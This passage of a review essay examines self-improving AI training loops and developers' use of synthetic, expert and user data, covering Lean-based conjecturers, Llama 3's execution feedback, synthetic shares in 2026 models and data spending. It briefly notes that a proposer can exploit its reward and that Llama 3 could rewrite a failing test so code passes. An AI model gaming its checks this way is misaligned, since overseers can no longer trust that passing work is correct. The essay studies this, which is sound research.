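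Many arrangements of theorems would violate the assumption. In a long chain, where each theorem links only to the ones before and after it, a set of 1,000 neighboring theorems has only two links to the outside. The conjecturer can then add at most two theorems per round, so growth is linear at best. Chen and Li also mention clusters with few links between them, which might describe separate branches of mathematics. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 theorems with ten links each, and only 20 of those links leave the cluster. Then κ must be at least 500, and the guarantee requires ε below one in 500,000.

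A theorem that needs a new idea might have no neighbor that the current prover can prove. The theoretical model also assumes that the same type of prover can learn every later distribution equally well. A real prover has a fixed size and a limit on the length of its proofs. Only finitely many proofs fit within any such limit, so exponential growth would eventually end unless the prover could handle ever longer proofs.

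The theorem counts proofs regardless of their value, so endless variations on arithmetic would satisfy it. Chen and Li therefore also count theorems that lie within a few steps of something the prover knows, which favors knowledge spread over many clusters. They propose a conjecturer that looks a few steps ahead and prefers neighbors leading into new areas. For one special kind of clustered graph, their bounds suggest that this conjecturer explores much faster than a random walk when the clusters are large.

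The theory does not require new human theorems in later rounds. Later rounds do take more draws from the starting collection, because some conjectures fail along the way. With an ε of 5%, the worst case is 13 times as many draws per usable theorem after 50 rounds and about 28,500 times as many after 200. But one starting theorem can begin many different paths, so the extra draws mainly require more computation.

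### Fields without a checker

Few fields have a checker like Lean. Bailey and colleagues point out that their conjecturer has an unusually easy task, because Lean can check proofs of any statement the conjecturer writes. A proposer of coding problems would also have to write tests, and a proposer of robot tasks would have to specify a goal, an environment and a way to measure success. Each addition gives the proposer another way to exploit its reward, as happened in the ungated self-play on Python.

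They also note that people learn from problems they set themselves despite checking their own answers imperfectly, so a perfect checker may not be necessary. *Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play*, a 2026 conference paper, provides some evidence for this in coding. Its method uses self-play to work on one hard problem at a time. It beat the alternatives at every strength of verifier tested, and its lead grew as the verifier got weaker. But solving one problem is a much shorter process than training a model for hundreds of rounds, during which a verifier's consistent mistakes can accumulate.

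The lessons about choosing tasks seem likely to carry over to other fields, because they don't depend on formal proof. Unsolved human problems gave the conjecturer a direction, and a separate judgement of quality kept its tasks from becoming absurd. The system's long run without fresh human data is harder to reproduce elsewhere, because it depended on a checker whose verdicts stayed correct however much the solver changed. In law or history, a self-improvement loop would need people or new evidence to correct its verdicts.

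Research mathematics also requires more than correct proofs. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, whereas researchers keep adding new ones. They consider it an open question how to give an AI system a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

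## Observation: what developers feed their models

Developers of general-purpose models need training data for every subject, including the many that have no checker like Lean. The data they use and buy is evidence from a much larger scale than most experiments. But this evidence is hard to interpret, because developers rarely train the same large model both with and without a given kind of data.

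### Llama 3 and its own code

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. It also reports that training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on code it had generated itself is "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)".

Meta then added execution feedback. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of existing code and tried to solve them. Software checked each solution for errors, first without running it and then by running tests the model had written. If a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Meta trained the model only on dialogues that passed every check, about a million in all, and repeated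 the process over several rounds with the improved model.

This fits the theory that a loop needs outside information to choose among its outputs, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Meta reports the failure from "initial experiments" and gives no scores with and without execution feedback, so the size of the effect is unknown. The code snippets also came from outside the loop, so the executor was not the only outside source. And after a failed test, the model could change the test instead of the code, so some programs may have passed only because the model made the test easier.

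For tasks such as writing documentation, where running the code reveals little about quality, Meta used existing code as the reference. The model documented a piece of code, tried to rebuild it from the documentation alone, and judged the result against the original. This produced about 1.2 million dialogues.

Judging without such a reference worked less well at first. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade answers to coding prompts for correctness and style, and kept only the answers with perfect grades. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this removed many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised some answers to hard prompts until they passed.

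People remained involved, and their work became harder as the model improved. When Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools such as search engines, annotators began with single exchanges and moved on to tasks with several steps. Meta also identified math skills in which the model was weak and asked people for problems that required those skills.

### Synthetic text in recent models

Synthetic text has since become a major part of pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), one of the most detailed accounts, describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of them trained on 22 trillion tokens, and the largest, with 375 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion. The team reports that about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens, or 45%, were synthetic.

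The real share of synthetic text is probably higher than reported. In the mix on which the team based its final recipe, four categories of mostly generated text make up 44.8% of the tokens, or 9.9 trillion out of 22 trillion, and these alone account for the reported figure. But the "web" category also includes data from two NVIDIA collections, and about three quarters of the tokens the team kept from them are synthetic, such as rephrased pages.

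Two models from other developers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, generated most of the team's own synthetic data, so this was not a self-training loop.

Much of the generated text started from outside material. GPT-OSS wrote 259 million programming tasks, each based on one of 1,304 existing implementations of an algorithm or data structure, a snippet from one of 57 million Python files, and random settings for features such as difficulty and subject. For other data, the team took questions from sources such as Quora, had a model write follow-up questions, and retrieved eight documents for each of the resulting 6 million questions. GPT-OSS then used the documents to write 3.18 trillion tokens of text, including legal memoranda, plans and counterfactual arguments.

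The documents and random settings seem to have made the text more varied. The team measured repetition by how much a compression program could shrink the text. An earlier version of the pipeline, without retrieval or random settings, produced text that was much more repetitive than web text, while the final version's text nearly matched the web's. GPT-OSS's output still had noticeable patterns. For example, 73% of its programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", which the team removed.

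The team did not check most of this text. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with known answers or run the generated programs. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of useful tokens, and that in a document containing "2 + 2 = 5", only the 5 is wrong. The argument seems reasonable for one round of training on another model's output, but it may not hold over many rounds of self-training. The largest K2-Horizon model did get outside feedback after pretraining, when it was trained on tasks in environments such as code sandboxes and search engines, and a verifier scored the results.

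The team also had to decide how much web text to use. In runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models, a mix with 23.0% web text and more instruction data averaged 40.5, while a mix with 36.8% web text averaged 36.6. The team then used smaller runs to predict the scores of a 31-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The web-heavy mix had the higher predicted score, 57.4 to 55.1, so the team chose it. This suggests that broad web text becomes more valuable as models grow, but the prediction was for a model about 20 times larger than any used to fit the loss curves, trained on about 340 times as much data.

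NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web pages together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the rest. NVIDIA added 173 billion tokens of new code from GitHub, which would be less than 1% of the total if the model saw each token once.

Small additions on a particular subject can still have a large effect. In an experiment with a smaller model, NVIDIA added data derived from court decisions, regulations and contracts, and the average score on legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. In another experiment, NVIDIA added questions that a Qwen3 model wrote from facts in Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40% to 50%. Models wrote much of this material using facts from documents.

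Some synthetic collections are now used to train many models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection. The K2-Horizon team also used part of that collection. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated one of its instruction datasets. Models from different companies may therefore share errors that came from the same few generators. If later Qwen and DeepSeek models also trained on the collection, the companies would together form a feedback loop, even though none of them trained a model directly on its own output.

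*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic data on a similar scale. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

Other developers rely much more on ordinary web pages and documents. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists the first-stage data for OLMo 3, the successor to the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested, as 76.9% general web text and 12.6% academic PDFs, with code and mathematics making up the rest. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Some web pages are machine-written, so these figures are not exact measures of human writing.

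*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens that includes mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but does not say how much of it is synthetic.

| Source | Pretraining tokens | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | 22 trillion for four models, about 15 trillion for the largest | About 10 trillion tokens, probably more |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Part of a web category that makes up 49%, then 38% |
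| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | Mixes of 10 and 20 trillion | More than 8 trillion tokens generated |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | Part of the 70% that came from NVIDIA |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than 32 trillion | Amount not given |

### Spending on experts and environments

Although models can generate trillions of tokens, developers are spending more on human experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who produce training data, explains why. A computer can test whether a program works, but there is no objective test for a good financial analysis or advertisement. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

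One worker, whom the article calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to AI. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a list of criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, but the list can then serve as a verifier for many attempts, so a few hours of expert work may support a lot of training. Like other verifiers, though, the list can reward only the qualities that its criteria cover.

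Mercor, which hired Katya, supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarizes a report by The Information on Mercor's finances. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million in six months. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives an example of the rates.

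In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody has an obvious interest in this claim, but Mercor's growth so far is consistent with it. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI developers spend more than $10 billion a year on training data, most of it from about five companies. It adds that there are no good statistics.

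Developers also buy training environments, in which a model can attempt tasks and get a score. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo describes startups that build copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel for this purpose. Palazzolo suspects that the startups' boom may soon end, but mainly because they have little protection against competitors, not because developers no longer need data.

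Figures for spending on environments vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first was a possible budget and the second covers only suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both are well below the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for training in 2025, according to another Epoch AI analysis.

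Environments could replace some human feedback. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs them. Mercor claimed $2 billion in annual recurring revenue at the time, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). People still have to design each environment and decide what counts as success. A model also cannot learn anything new from a copy of Excel about the businesses that use the real program.

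### User conversations

Conversations with users could provide a continuing supply of fresh data, although the model writes much of the text in them. Users ask new questions, paste in documents and mention recent events. They also correct mistakes, but unreliably, because someone who doesn't know the answer may accept a wrong one.

Little public evidence shows how developers use such conversations. In her second job for Mercor, Katya rated chatbot conversations that seemed to involve real users, many of them apparently practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The ratings may have served to train a model or only to evaluate one.

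Developers' own documents are not always clear either. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compares what developers disclose about pretraining. Llama 2's documentation met the paper's criterion for disclosing whether usage data went into training, but Llama 3.1's did not. Meta's practice may have stayed the same even though its disclosure changed.

### Human and machine text on the web

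Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the usable stock of public human text is roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range of about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the estimated size of the indexed web and adjusted for quality and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is about a tenth of their central estimate.

A developer can have much less good text available. The K2-Horizon team's main web collection contained 6.75 trillion tokens after filtering and deduplication, and only 1.9 trillion of these were in the two highest quality tiers. The collection does not include all public text, and most of the team's multilingual data was separate. Still, these figures help explain why a developer training on 20 trillion tokens would repeat or rewrite its best documents.

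Some new web pages are written by language models. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, but it does not report how many it removes. A well-written article by a language model might pass such a filter.

Estimates of the share of AI-written pages depend heavily on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 30% of new pages. If it catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share is 29%. If it still catches 90% but wrongly flags 15% of human pages, the true share is 20%. If it wrongly flags 5% but catches only 60% of AI-written pages, the true share is 45%. Researchers can measure these error rates only on text of known origin, and the rates may change when new models come out. Pages that a person and a model wrote together do not fit either category.

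### Whether newer models have suffered

Recent benchmark scores show no sign of a general decline. DeepSeek compared the base versions of V4 and V3.2, meaning the models before any further training. V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters as V3.2 but scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. The larger V4-Pro scored higher on 21. Scores also improved on rare knowledge, which theory predicts a collapsing model would lose first. On MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in many languages, V3.2 scored 38.7, V4-Flash 42.2 and V4-Pro 51.1.

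DeepSeek changed many things at once, so these results don't show that machine-written web pages are harmless. It introduced a new architecture, improved its filters and built a larger multilingual corpus, partly to capture rare knowledge. If machine-written pages lowered a score by two points and the other changes raised it by five, the score would still rise by three.

Filtering alone can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues describe a filtered web dataset, DCLM-Baseline, on which a 7-billion-parameter model reached 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 40% less computation than the previous state of the art. Developers also tend to add to their old data rather than replace it. DeepSeek built its new corpus on top of the one for V3, and the K2-Horizon team extended an earlier corpus. In experiments, keeping old data prevented or slowed collapse, so steady progress by developers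 who keep theirs is weak evidence of what would happen if they replaced it.

After its final stage of mid-training, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 92.5% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 89.5% on MMLU. Qwen3.5 scored 90.0% and 92.8%, respectively. One might expect this pattern from heavy use of synthetic reasoning, since generated solutions may have improved K2-Horizon's calculation more than its knowledge of facts, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to synthetic data.

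Later in training, the K2-Horizon team trained the smallest model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and the variety of the model's output collapsed. The team then alternated between mathematics and coding.

### What observation cannot show

Developers' purchases show that they expect human data to be useful, but not that they need it. If a developer pays $100 million for expert data that teaches a model a legal skill six months sooner, the purchase may be worthwhile even if self-training would eventually have taught the same skill. K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens, in turn, do not show that human text is unnecessary, because they were made using web documents, existing code and other models' knowledge.

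Developers disclose little about their pretraining data. Islam and Zaman scored 41 releases or groups of models from 17 families on 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure, and the average score was 8.9. Models with publicly available weights but limited access to their training data and code averaged 5.2, while more fully open models averaged 16.1. Only three entries met the standard for describing which subjects their data covered, and none met the standard for reporting overlap between training and test data.

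Disclosure has also declined in some model families. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3, while Qwen's fell from 5 to 3 and later returned to 5. A low score means only that the public documents did not meet the criteria. Islam and Zaman used GPT-5.6 for the first round of scoring and then checked every score themselves. They could not measure independent agreement because the second reviewer could see the earlier scores.

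The sample includes only open-weight models, so it leaves out the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent buyers of expert data. Only the developers can measure how much those purchases matter, because doing so requires comparing otherwise similar training runs with and without the purchased data.
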